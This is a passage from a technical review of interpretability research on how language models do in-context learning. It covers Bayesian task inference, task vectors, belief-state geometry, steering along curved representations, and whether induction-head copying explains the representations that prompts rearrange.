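A task vector describes the state a model reaches after several demonstrations, and Bayesian accounts try to explain how it reaches that state. According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), the earliest was *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). They argue that because training documents tend to stay consistent over long stretches, a model can predict such text better if it infers what the document's parts have in common. Given a prompt, it can likewise infer the concept that the demonstrations share.

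On this account, the model starts with a probability for each candidate task $k$ and updates it with each example:

$$P(k \mid \text{examples}) \;\propto\; P(k)\prod_i P(\text{example}_i \mid k).$$

In this literature, a belief is a probability distribution over the possible tasks. Suppose there are two tasks, equally likely at first, and each example is three times as probable under task 1 as under task 2. The odds in favour of task 1 start at 1:1 and rise to 3:1, 9:1 and 27:1 after one, two and three examples.

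If the hidden state represents this belief as a mixture of the two task vectors, it should lie at $P_1\boldsymbol{\theta}_1 + P_2\boldsymbol{\theta}_2$. If the origin is the midpoint between the two vectors, then $\boldsymbol{\theta}_2 = -\boldsymbol{\theta}_1$. Since $P_1 + P_2 = 1$, this position simplifies to $(2P_1 - 1)\,\boldsymbol{\theta}_1$.

| Examples | Probability of task 1 | Position of the hidden state |
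|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | $0.5\,\boldsymbol{\theta}_1$ |
| 2 | 0.9 | $0.8\,\boldsymbol{\theta}_1$ |
| 3 | 0.96 | $0.93\,\boldsymbol{\theta}_1$ |

Although the examples are equally strong evidence, each one should move the hidden state less than the one before. This is much more specific than predicting that the hidden state will eventually approach the right task vector.

The Bayesian account also makes a prediction about behaviour alone. If the order of the examples doesn't matter, a learner's current belief must equal the average of its possible next beliefs (the martingale property). Say the examples are coin tosses, with heads 75% likely under task 1 and 25% likely under task 2, and the two tasks start out equally likely. After one head, the belief in task 1 is 0.75. A second head, with probability 0.625, would raise it to 0.9, and a tail, with probability 0.375, would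 return it to 0.5. The average is $0.625\times 0.9 + 0.375\times 0.5 = 0.75$. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence from other researchers that large language models violate this property. If so, their in-context learning can only be approximately Bayesian.

### Belief states in small transformers

The idea that beliefs have a visible geometry in transformers goes back to Shai, Marzen and colleagues' *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained small transformers on text from processes that move between a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. One example process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees a 1 should assign probability 2/3 to its being the fixed 1 and 1/3 to its being the random bit. If another 1 follows, that second 1 must be the random bit, so the next token will be 0.

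With three states, a belief is three probabilities that sum to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs that a reader can reach form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to map the transformer's hidden states, each a list of 64 numbers, onto these beliefs, and the mapped points closely reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to only 20% of the data still worked on the rest. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, all the points collapsed to the centre.

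A belief can contain more information than predicting the next token requires. In the repeating process, a reader expects 0 and 1 equally at the start and after seeing "10", but the next token could be the random bit only at the start. Shai and colleagues tested such cases with another process, in which many beliefs give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much more closely than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). These beliefs appeared only when the researchers combined the hidden states from all layers. The experiments did not test whether the network calculates its beliefs by Bayesian updating.

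### Mixtures of task vectors

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, applied a similar approach to beliefs about tasks. They trained small transformers on sequences that each came from one of several tasks, without labels identifying the task. In one experiment, each task was a loaded die and the sequence was a series of rolls. In another, each task was a Markov chain, which sets the probability of each token given the one before. In a third, each task was a linear regression with six weights. The networks for dice and Markov chains had 6 layers and hidden states of 128 numbers, and the one for regression had 16 layers.

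Yan and colleagues define the task vector $\boldsymbol{\theta}_k$ as the average hidden state for task $k$ minus the average over all tasks, in the limit of a long sequence. They then test four properties:

- In a long sequence, the hidden state depends only on the task and the current token.
- The contributions of the task and the token add up, without interacting.
- In a shorter sequence, the hidden state contains a mixture of task vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to one.
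- These weights equal the Bayesian probabilities of the tasks.

Together, the properties mean that the hidden state at position $t$ is approximately

$$\mathbf{h}_t \approx \boldsymbol{\mu}_t + \sum_k P(k \mid s_1,\dots,s_t)\,\boldsymbol{\theta}_k + \boldsymbol{\nu}_{s_t},$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_t$ is the overall average and $\boldsymbol{\nu}_{s_t}$ depends on the current token $s_t$.

With three tasks, this held well in the middle layers. At the end of the sequence, the task and current token explained more than 91% of the variance in every layer reported. The mixture weights closely followed the Bayesian probabilities as evidence accumulated. The representation was not additive in the last layers of the Markov-chain model, where about half of the explained variance came from interactions between task and token. This is understandable because the last layers have to produce the predictions,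 and the same token leads to different predictions under different chains.

The agreement with the Bayesian probabilities is the most important of these results, because many learners that settle on one point per task would pass the long-sequence tests. Yan and colleagues also intervened by setting the mixture to random proportions, then compared the model's output with the prediction those proportions imply. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, fell from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains and from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice. The intervention failed when they assigned the task vectors to the wrong tasks, so the individual vectors matter, not just the plane that contains them.

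### Tasks outside the training set

Mixtures of known tasks cannot represent every new task. The vectors for three dice form a triangle, which has two dimensions, but the probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five. After many rolls of a fourth die, a learner that considered only the three known dice would become almost certain that it was seeing whichever of them fitted best. To predict the new die well, it would have to track how often each face comes up. Yan and colleagues prove a related result, that a model cannot both predict new tasks accurately and stay close to the task-vector subspace if the tasks vary in many more dimensions than the subspace has.

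They then trained models on three common tasks, which supplied 90% of the sequences, and a varying number of rare tasks, which shared the remaining 10%. Models trained with few rare tasks treated a new task as if it had to be one of the familiar ones. Models trained with many rare tasks predicted from the statistics of the sequence itself and did better on new tasks. These two modes resemble the possibilities that Brown and colleagues left open, recognising a task from training and learning one afresh, and both can exist in one model. The difference may come from the amount of data per rare task rather than the number of tasks, because adding rare tasks left less data for each. When Yan and colleagues kept the amount of data per rare task constant, the change from one mode to the other disappeared over the range they could test.

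In the models that handled new tasks well, the hidden states for those tasks were nearly at right angles to the plane of the common task vectors. This is weak evidence by itself, because in 128 dimensions a random direction has on average only 1.6% of its squared length in any given plane. Yan and colleagues got better evidence by suppressing one of two parts of the hidden state, either the task-vector subspace or a subspace at right angles to it that they had found by optimisation on held-out rare tasks. The table gives the share of the benefit from context that each intervention removed. At 100%, context no longer helps, and above that it makes predictions worse.

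| | Task-vector subspace: common tasks | Task-vector subspace: new tasks | Other subspace: common tasks | Other subspace: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

The interventions on the other subspace subtracted more than the whole component, which reverses it instead of deleting it. But doing the same to random directions removed only 2 to 3% of the benefit, so the damage was specific to that subspace. The model appears to use largely separate directions to recognize familiar tasks and to adapt to new ones, although the experiment does not show how it adapts.

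Even in small transformers, some tasks have no stable task vector. In another experiment, each task was a particular string of balanced brackets, and the brackets appeared one by one among random tokens. At some points in the string, the task and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variance in the hidden states. The hidden states encoded the whole sequence of brackets so far, which explained about 97% of the variance. The number of brackets still open explained only 16 to 42%.

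### Curved surfaces of beliefs

A mixture makes sense for a few separate tasks, but when the unknown is a continuous quantity, the hidden states for different values may form a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution, so the model had inferred both the mean and the standard deviation.

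Sarfati and colleagues kept the standard deviation at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700. The hidden states traced a smooth curve. Linear probes distinguished nine means with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 became less accurate further along the curve, because the directions that encode the mean change as the mean changes.

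The curve affects steering, which means changing a model's output by changing its hidden states. The usual method moves the hidden states in a straight line. To shift a prediction's mean from 300 to 500, it adds half the difference between the average hidden states for 700 and 300. When Sarfati and colleagues did this, the prediction's standard deviation rose well above 100, but it stayed close to 100 when they moved the hidden states along a curve fitted through the averages for intermediate means. A third method, which followed the changing directions of the probes, also kept the standard deviation stable, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

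This is consistent with the mixtures in small transformers, because the goals differ. A model that is unsure whether the mean is 300 or 700 should predict a wide range of numbers, since an equal mixture of the two distributions has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. If the model is instead confident that the mean is 500, it should predict a narrow range. Moving in a straight line between two hidden states may be right for representing the uncertainty but wrong for representing the confident estimate.

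Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared moving a hidden state along a curve with moving it in a straight line, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". In Llama 3.1 8B, the average hidden states for the seven possible answers form a loop. When the researchers moved a hidden state around the loop from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday and then Wednesday along the way. When they moved it in a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle of the path unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any day.

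They scored each route by how far the predictions strayed from those the model makes without intervention. Lower is better:

| Answers | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also searched for hidden states that would make the predictions change in the natural order. Although the search didn't have to follow the loop, its paths for weekdays matched the loop better ($R^2 = 0.77$) than straight lines did (0.42). For ages, the match was weaker (0.47, against 0.24 for straight lines).

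Moving along the curve changes answers more cleanly at intermediate points. But both routes start and end at the same hidden states, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer the curve if only the end point matters. The score also measures naturalness against the model's ordinary answers, which are fairly confident, so genuine uncertainty between Monday and Thursday would count as unnatural.

Following a curve also requires knowing where it is. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) point out in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* that existing methods need labelled averages and a known order, such as a line or a cycle, and propose one that needs neither. The extra work may not always be worthwhile. In tests on artificial data, *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that a non-linear method's advantage over a straight push grew with the curvature of the surface, which implies that a straight push is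 adequate on a nearly flat one.

### Following a story

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) looked for structure in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's judgements about short stories, similar to the obvious order of numbers and weekdays. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate the story from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. In one story, a boy falls down a hole, finds trapped creatures and frees them. The happiness rating dropped when the boy fell and recovered at the end.

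Bigelow and colleagues also recorded hidden states while the model read the story without any question about emotions. Linear probes predicted the later ratings with a typical error of about one point on the ten-point scale. They then compressed both the ratings and the hidden states into low-dimensional maps, in which each story traces a path. Distances between emotions on the two maps correlated at 0.92, and the map of the ratings also resembled one based on people's judgements of emotion words. Both comparisons are weaker evidence than they appear, because six emotions give only 15 distances. The same comparison between maps for arbitrary concepts gave a correlation of 0.71, so part of the agreement does not depend on a meaningful domain.

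The study used only straight pushes for steering, so it cannot show whether following the surface would work better. For emotions, the geometry did help predict side effects. Pushing towards sadness also raised anger and lowered happiness, and the effect that steering for one emotion had on another correlated with the distance between them on the map ($r = 0.65$). Distance did not predict the side effects for the arbitrary concepts.

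The "beliefs" here are ratings, and nobody knows what ratings an ideal reader would give after each sentence. So the study can show that the model's judgements change along orderly paths, but not that the changes follow Bayes' rule.

### From small transformers to language models

That difficulty applies to pretrained models in general. The researchers chose the tasks for the small transformers, so they could calculate the correct probabilities. They can't do this for a language model because there is no list of its training tasks. Shai and colleagues add that a full belief about natural language would need more dimensions than the hidden state has, so a language model could store only a compressed version.

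Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using word tasks from the work on function vectors. As demonstrations accumulated, the hidden states for familiar tasks approached the correct task vector, while those for tasks with an unnatural change to the input or answer stayed nearly at right angles to the task vectors. All the models showed this pattern, and in all but Gemma 3 4B, the task vectors accounted for the largest share of the hidden states at middle depth. However, the researchers had to assume which tasks were new to the models, and vectors are even more likely to be nearly at right angles by chance in thousands of dimensions than in 128.

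They also gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas. The weight on the right persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. That fits the Bayesian account, but a prototype learner's running average would also eventually settle on the right persona. Distinguishing the two would require comparing the speed of the change against the correct probabilities, which are unknown here.

Sarfati and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 a list of numbers drawn from a distribution whose mean switched from 300 to 700 after the first 1,000 numbers. A Bayesian learner that assumes a fixed distribution would average over the whole list, so 100 numbers after the switch it would estimate the mean at only about 336. Llama 3.2 moved to the new mean much faster, and its predictions became more spread out for about 300 tokens. This rules out that learner, but not a Bayesian learner that allows for sudden changes,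 which would also adapt quickly. When the distribution switched repeatedly, the model adapted faster each time, as such a learner might.

The oldest part of this account has the best support in pretrained models: a vector at a middle layer can specify a simple task, and inserting it changes the model's answers. The evidence that the model weighs several tasks by mixing their vectors is much weaker, and one result fits poorly with that idea. Todd and colleagues found that adding two function vectors can, to some extent, make a model perform a task that combines both. If the mixture represented uncertainty, the model should instead divide its probability between the two tasks' answers. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their account by intervening in pretrained models. One test would be to mix two task vectors in proportions of 75% and 25% and check whether the model's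 probabilities for the two answers follow those proportions.

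## Can a prompt give familiar words a new arrangement, and does the model use it?

A task vector is a single point that encodes what to do with an input. Other prompts define relationships among many words, which a model might represent by arranging many points. For example, if a prompt repeatedly puts "apple" next to "rock" and never next to "mango", the model could move its representation of "apple" closer to that of "rock" than to that of "mango", even though "apple" has far more in common with "mango" in ordinary text. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, found that Llama 3.1 8B rearranges its representations in this way. Researchers disagree about why the new arrangement appears and whether the model uses it.

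### A grid of unrelated words

Park and colleagues placed 16 common words with no obvious connection, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then generated a random walk, which moves at each step to a random horizontal or vertical neighbour. The model received only the resulting list of words, for example "apple bird milk sand sun plane", and had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word.

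They also used a ring and a hexagonal (honeycomb) lattice. For the ring, the prompt contained random pairs of neighbours instead of a walk. They averaged each word's hidden states at one layer over the last 50 tokens of the prompt, then plotted these averages along their first two principal components.

With enough context, the averages at layer 26 of 32 formed a recognisable grid, with neighbouring words side by side. The grid was wider in the middle than at the edges, which Park and colleagues attribute to the walk visiting the central words more often. In the ring experiment, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides around layer 26, matching their positions in the ring. Four other Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, gave similar results.

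Park and colleagues describe a similar finding in people by Garvert, Dolan and Behrens (2017), who showed participants random walks through a graph of visual objects. Brain scans revealed a structured representation of the graph in the hippocampal-entorhinal cortex.

### Dirichlet energy

To measure how well the representations match a graph, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between linked words:

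$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_i - \mathbf{h}_j \rVert^2.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the average hidden state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. The sum counts every link twice, once in each direction.

Four words linked in a ring, A–B–C–D–A, can sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. If linked words are at adjacent corners, all four links have a squared length of 1, and the energy is $2 \times 4 = 8$. If C and D swap places, the links B–C and D–A become diagonals with a squared length of 2, and the energy rises to $2 \times (1 + 1 + 2 + 2) = 12$.

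Energy also falls if all the representations move closer together, and it is zero if they are identical. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with standardised representations and got similar but noisier results. Dividing the energy by the summed squared distance between all pairs of words, linked or not, also corrects for scale. That sum is 16 for both squares, so the normalised energies are 0.5 and 0.75. Four equidistant words, with no trace of the ring, would have a normalised energy of 0.67.

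Low energy also explains why the graph shows up in the principal components. The energy is a sum of contributions from each coordinate. On the square, each coordinate is $+\tfrac12$ for two words and $-\tfrac12$ for the other two. A coordinate contributes 4 if words with the same value are neighbours (a smooth coordinate) and 8 if the values alternate around the ring. The uncrossed square has two smooth coordinates, so its energy is $4+4=8$, while the crossed square has one smooth and one alternating coordinate, so its energy is $4+8=12$.

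If the words' representations have to spread out, their energy is therefore lowest when they spread most along smooth patterns, in which linked words have similar values. Principal components are the directions of greatest spread, so they show these patterns. Park and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the representations minimise the energy while keeping a fixed minimum spread in several directions, the first two principal components are the two smoothest patterns on the graph, apart from the one that gives every word the same value. On a ring, these two patterns place the words around a circle.

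In Llama, the components closely matched the patterns for the grid and the ring, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.95, but the similarities for the hexagonal lattice were only about 0.75. The theorem, however, describes only what a low-energy arrangement looks like. Any process that moves linked words closer together would produce a similar arrangement, whether or not the model is searching for the graph's structure.

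### Is the model doing more than memorising?

Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gives to valid neighbours. As the prompt grew, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They conclude that the model learns the structure first and that the new arrangement then lets it make valid predictions. This order fits their account, but it would also arise if the arrangement were a side effect that appears with less context than valid predictions require.

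They also compared Llama with a simple memoriser, which answers correctly once the current word has appeared earlier in the prompt. If the prompt contains $l$ words drawn at random from $n$, the probability of this is

$$p = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}.$$

With 50 words on a ring, the memoriser would be right 87% of the time after 100 words, and one that needs two earlier appearances would be right 60% of the time. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then more steeply, unlike either memoriser's, and the steeper rise began later for larger graphs.

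This comparison rules out a perfect memoriser, but not a model that copies from the prompt unreliably. On hexagonal lattices, Llama was generally less accurate than both memorisers, so those results don't suggest that it uses a more sophisticated method.

Park and colleagues also moved the representation of the prompt's last word to another word's position along the top principal components, then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word.

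| Change to the last word | Ring | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 17% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% |
| First two components | 61% | 57% |
| First three components | 77% | 68% |

The components clearly affect the predictions, but they also help distinguish the words from one another. Moving "apple" to the position of "rock" may therefore simply make the model treat "apple" as "rock". A model that looks up what followed "rock" earlier in the prompt would then change its answer in the same way, without using distances on the grid.

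### Days of the week in the wrong order

The 16 words had no strong prior arrangement, but models already represent the days of the week as a ring. Park and colleagues shuffled the seven days around a new ring and gave the model random pairs of neighbours from it. At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the normal order of the week, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

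The model at first predicted days according to the normal week, but this tendency soon weakened, and with enough context its predictions followed the new ring well. The energy for the new ring also decreased along the third and fourth components. The largest components can therefore preserve an arrangement that the model's answers no longer follow, so a plot of the first two components is a poor guide to what the model is doing.

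### The copying explanation

A random walk can be continued without any map. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the walk, the two words must be neighbours, so "bird" is a valid answer the next time "apple" appears. The previous-token heads and induction heads that Yang and colleagues switched off can do this kind of copying. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how the two work together:

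1. At "bird", a previous-token head copies information about "apple" into the hidden state.
2. When "apple" appears again, an induction head searches for a hidden state containing the information that "apple" came just before. It finds "bird" and makes that word more likely as the next token.

Two layers are necessary because "bird" and the second "apple" initially share no information that attention could match (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, 2025).

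In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) argues that this mechanism explains both the accuracy and the grid. To test this, Arditi ranked the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B by how strongly each behaved like a previous-token head or an induction head, then switched off the top-ranked ones.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy after a long walk | Grid in the principal components |
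|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | – |
| 32 induction heads | About 0.40 | Still visible |
| 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 | Disrupted |

Switching off just the top four induction heads reduced accuracy to about 0.60, and switching off just the top two previous-token heads reduced it to below 0.60. The most informative result is that the grid was visible even when accuracy was only 0.40. If the model predicted neighbours mainly by reading them off the grid, accuracy should have been much higher. But 0.40 is still above the roughly 0.20 expected from guessing among the 16 words, and even without the 32 induction heads, accuracy rose as the walk got longer. Weaker induction heads or some other mechanism could explain the remaining accuracy.

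The grid itself may come from the first step of the copying. A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the representation of "apple" would then contain "apple" plus a blend of its neighbours. Arditi simulated this with a random vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ for each word and a single round of mixing,

$$\mathbf{m}_i = \mathbf{e}_i + \frac{1}{k_i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}\,\mathbf{e}_j,$$

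where $\mathbf{m}_i$ is the mixed vector, $k_i$ is the number of neighbours of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ marks the links as before. The original vectors showed no structure, but after mixing, their first two principal components showed a clear four-by-four grid.

The ring of four words shows why this works. Suppose A, B, C and D start as vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, so every pair is 1.41 apart. After mixing, A becomes $A + \tfrac12(B + D)$ and B becomes $B + \tfrac12(A + C)$. The distance between them falls to 1, while A and C, which are not linked, are still 1.41 apart. One round of averaging, with no search for the structure, has moved the four words from equal distances to the corners of the uncrossed square and lowered the energy from 16 to 8.

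Individual hidden states in Llama fit this explanation. The hidden state for "math" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the word before it, whether that word was "plane" or "egg".

Arditi acknowledges that the simulation is much simpler than the model. Real heads transform the information they copy, and many layers process it afterwards. The simulation also doesn't explain why the grid appears only after many words, since previous-token heads are active from the start.

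### Is copying enough?

*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) independently replicated the map that Park and colleagues found. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) tested whether copying is a sufficient explanation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts that mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring, in segments of 100 tokens, and varied the share of each. They conclude that the model both copies recent steps and infers the overall structure, but copying alone could explain more of their results than they allow.

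The model needed more context to learn the grid than the ring. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret this as a bias against complicated graphs, because listing the grid's 24 links takes 96 bits and the ring's 16 links take 64. Copying could also produce this difference, although they expected it to show no such bias. A long walk takes any particular step, such as "apple" to "bird", once every 48 words on average on the grid and once every 32 on the ring, so a model that needs to see a step several times before copying it reliably would also learn the grid more slowly.

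When the two graphs shared the same 16 words and contributed equally to the prompt, both were visible in the representations, in perpendicular sets of principal components. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two. But principal components are always perpendicular, and a blend could still show both graphs. The smooth patterns of two unrelated graphs on 16 words are usually nearly perpendicular, so mixing each word with its neighbours from both graphs should leave both sets visible.

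Their energy measurements don't support their conclusion either. A better match to the graph should have lowered the normalised energy, but for the ring it was 0.785 with a short context and 0.828 ± 0.076 with 1,400 tokens.

In one intervention, Kowalyshyn and colleagues replaced the final hidden state of a ring prompt with that of a grid prompt ending in the same word. In late layers, this almost completely changed the model's preference from ring neighbours to grid neighbours, even for links that had never appeared in the ring prompt. But those links could have appeared in the grid prompt, and by a late layer the grid prompt's final hidden state may already contain successors the model copied from that prompt.

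Another intervention added the average difference between grid and ring hidden states to ring prompts. This produced about 45% of the full change in preference, while random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. Copying specific steps doesn't easily explain this result, because one direction for all prompts cannot contain the particular neighbours of every word. But the direction might work by making the grid's central words more likely in general, since they have more neighbours on the grid than on the ring. The direction was also much less effective for links that had not appeared in the prompt.

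A cleaner test would leave some links out of a long grid walk altogether and check whether the model still predicts them, which it could do if it had worked out the grid but not if it only copies.

### Applying the map later

If the map is a byproduct of copying, a model should struggle with tasks that copying cannot solve. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), using three Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (13 billion). They arranged 16 or 25 words in a grid or a line. They call a representation inert if it is detectable in the hidden states but has no causal effect on the answer.

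The first experiment changed only the format of the prompt. In one version, the walk was part of the model's own unfinished reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in a new reply, which put only a few extra tokens between the walk and the answer. Across 1,000 random arrangements of the words, the models reliably gave a valid next word in the first version but struggled in the second.

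The map was about equally good in both versions. Lepori and colleagues compared them on normalised energy and on the correlation between distances in the hidden states and distances on the graph. The small difference they found favoured the version in which the models failed. Lengthening the walks to 1,500 words didn't solve the problem.

This is good evidence that a map in the hidden states does not guarantee a correct answer, and the copying explanation accounts for the failure. When the model continues the walk, the current token is the last word of the walk, so an induction head can find its earlier occurrences. In a new reply, the current token is a formatting marker. The model has to retrieve the last word of the walk before it can find that word's successors, which a simple induction head doesn't do.

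The second experiment depended more directly on the map. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two rows below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The walk never moves two rows in a single step, so the model cannot solve the task by copying a word that followed the new word in the walk. Lepori and colleagues also tested a rule that moves down one row. On a grid, choosing a neighbour at random would give the right answer to this rule about a third of the time.

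The open-weight models did poorly overall. Their best results on grids were around 40%, for both rules on the four-by-four grid, and a model might reach even that without using a map. For the two-row rule, that grid has only eight pairs, and the prompt gave six of them. The examples and the question left only three words unused, so a model that picked one of them at random would be right 33% of the time.

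Accuracy was usually much higher when the prompt instead listed the coordinates of every word, and some models exceeded 75% on the four-by-four grid, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. The same words also matched the grid less well in the examples of the rule, where the models needed the map, than in the walk. Mixing with the previous word would also produce this difference, because the examples of the two-row rule pair words that are not neighbours.

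Written reasoning helped only partly. Lepori and colleagues gave the rule task to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt listed the coordinates, both Gemini models scored close to 100%. They also usually identified a random walk as coming from a grid of the right size, although this is much easier than placing every word correctly. Restricting reasoning generally lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy but sometimes raised Flash's, so longer reasoning does not reliably recover the map.

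### Stating the order outright

A prompt can also state a new arrangement directly. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) listed the weekdays in a new order and told models that only this order was valid and that the last day leads back to the first. The prompt ended with a question, such as which day comes two steps after Monday. They tested eight models from the Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3.1 families.

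They measured the arrangement at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers. For each weekday, they averaged the hidden state over 36 questions about that day. They then calculated the rank correlation between the distances separating these averages and the distances around a ring, once with the days in the new order and once with the normal week. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of distances rank in the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

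| Model | Match with the new order | Match with the normal week |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.81 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 |

In the larger models, the new order almost completely replaced the normal week. Llama 3.1 8B did not form the new ring (0.08). The arrangement also appeared when the prompt only mentioned a day or asked for a short story, so the questions about steps did not create it. A stated rule could also change the overall shape. When David and Fomin told the models that the weekdays formed a family tree, the hidden states in Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B grouped the days by level in the tree, and the ring disappeared.

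Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states of the weekday words themselves and found that the two largest components still reflected the normal order of the week. David and Fomin also found the normal order at the day's own token in the question, but the new order was dominant by the end of the sentence, after the model had combined the day with the stated rule. The two studies therefore seem to conflict partly because they took measurements at different places in the prompt. Their prompts also differed, since David and Fomin stated the new order and Park and colleagues only gave examples of it.

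Mixing each word with its predecessor cannot explain the new ring in the same way, because the question mentions only one day, without its neighbours. The model has to bring in information from the list, which could include the day's position as well as its neighbours. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) gave models short lists of facts, such as what Alice eats and what Bob eats, and found that the hidden state after a question depends mainly on whether the relevant fact came first, second or later. Adding a vector for the change from one position to another, computed from other lists, switched the answer to the intended fact in 84% of cases in Qwen 2.5 7B, 54% in Gemma 3 4B and 36% in Llama 3.1 8B.

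Position alone would put the first and last days far apart instead of joining them into a ring. David and Fomin divided the distance between those two days by the typical distance between neighbours. In Gemma 4 31B, this ratio was 2.09 for a plain list, 1.09 when the prompt stated that the last day leads to the first, and 1.47 when the prompt expressed this only with position numbers, without naming the two days together. In Qwen 3.5 27B, position numbers reduced the ratio only from 1.96 to 1.85, so in that model the ring may depend partly on which names appear next to each other.

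### What the model uses

To test whether the model uses the new order, David and Fomin replaced the hidden state of the day in the question with that of another day. If the question was about Monday and the replacement came from Thursday, a model that follows the new order should answer with the day after Thursday in that order. Gemma 4 31B did so every time, across 42 pairs of days and two shuffled orders. When the prompt gave the normal week, the same replacement always led to the normal successor, which is Friday in this example.

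The result was equally clear for Gemma 4 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. In the smaller models, the replacement worked only in early layers and sometimes under only one of the two orders. Gemma 4 E2B gave the expected answer in 90% of cases under the new order but in none under the normal weekday order.

David and Fomin conclude that the model computes its answer from a map that the prompt sets up, rather than looking it up in a fixed table. Their experiment rules out a fixed table, but the model could still be looking up the answer in the prompt, which lists the successor of every day. In that case, the replacement would change which day the model looks up, and the model would copy that day's successor from the list. David and Fomin also note that they have not shown which direction in the geometry carries the effect.

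Results from Qwen 3.5 9B are a reason to doubt that the ring is necessary. Its hidden states matched the normal week better than the new order, yet 89% of its answers after the replacement followed the new order. Accuracy on longer steps is another reason for doubt. The large models always named the next day in the new order correctly, but when they had to answer immediately, their average accuracy over one to six steps was 57% for Gemma 4 31B and 44% for Qwen 3.5 27B. When they worked through the order one day at a time, it was 100% and 99%. If the models could read positions off a ring, they should not have needed to go through every day in between.

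The studies by Lepori and colleagues and by David and Fomin conflict less than they seem to. Lepori and colleagues asked models to infer an arrangement from a walk and then make moves that the walk never showed. Their models improved when the prompt listed the coordinates. David and Fomin stated the arrangement, and their clearest evidence that models use it comes from a single step that the prompt spells out. Their models often failed when asked for several steps at once. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference between the studies, since Gemma 3 27B struggled in the first and Qwen 3.5 27B succeeded in the second, though Qwen 3.5 is a newer model.

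A direct comparison would give one model the same shuffled week in two prompts, one stating the order of the days and the other listing random pairs of neighbouring days. Researchers could measure the hidden states at the end of both prompts and ask for the day two steps ahead. They could then move the hidden state partway around the ring, to a point between two days, and check whether the answer shifts in the same direction. This shift would not be expected if the model only looked up names in the prompt.

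## Does more context straighten the path of representations?

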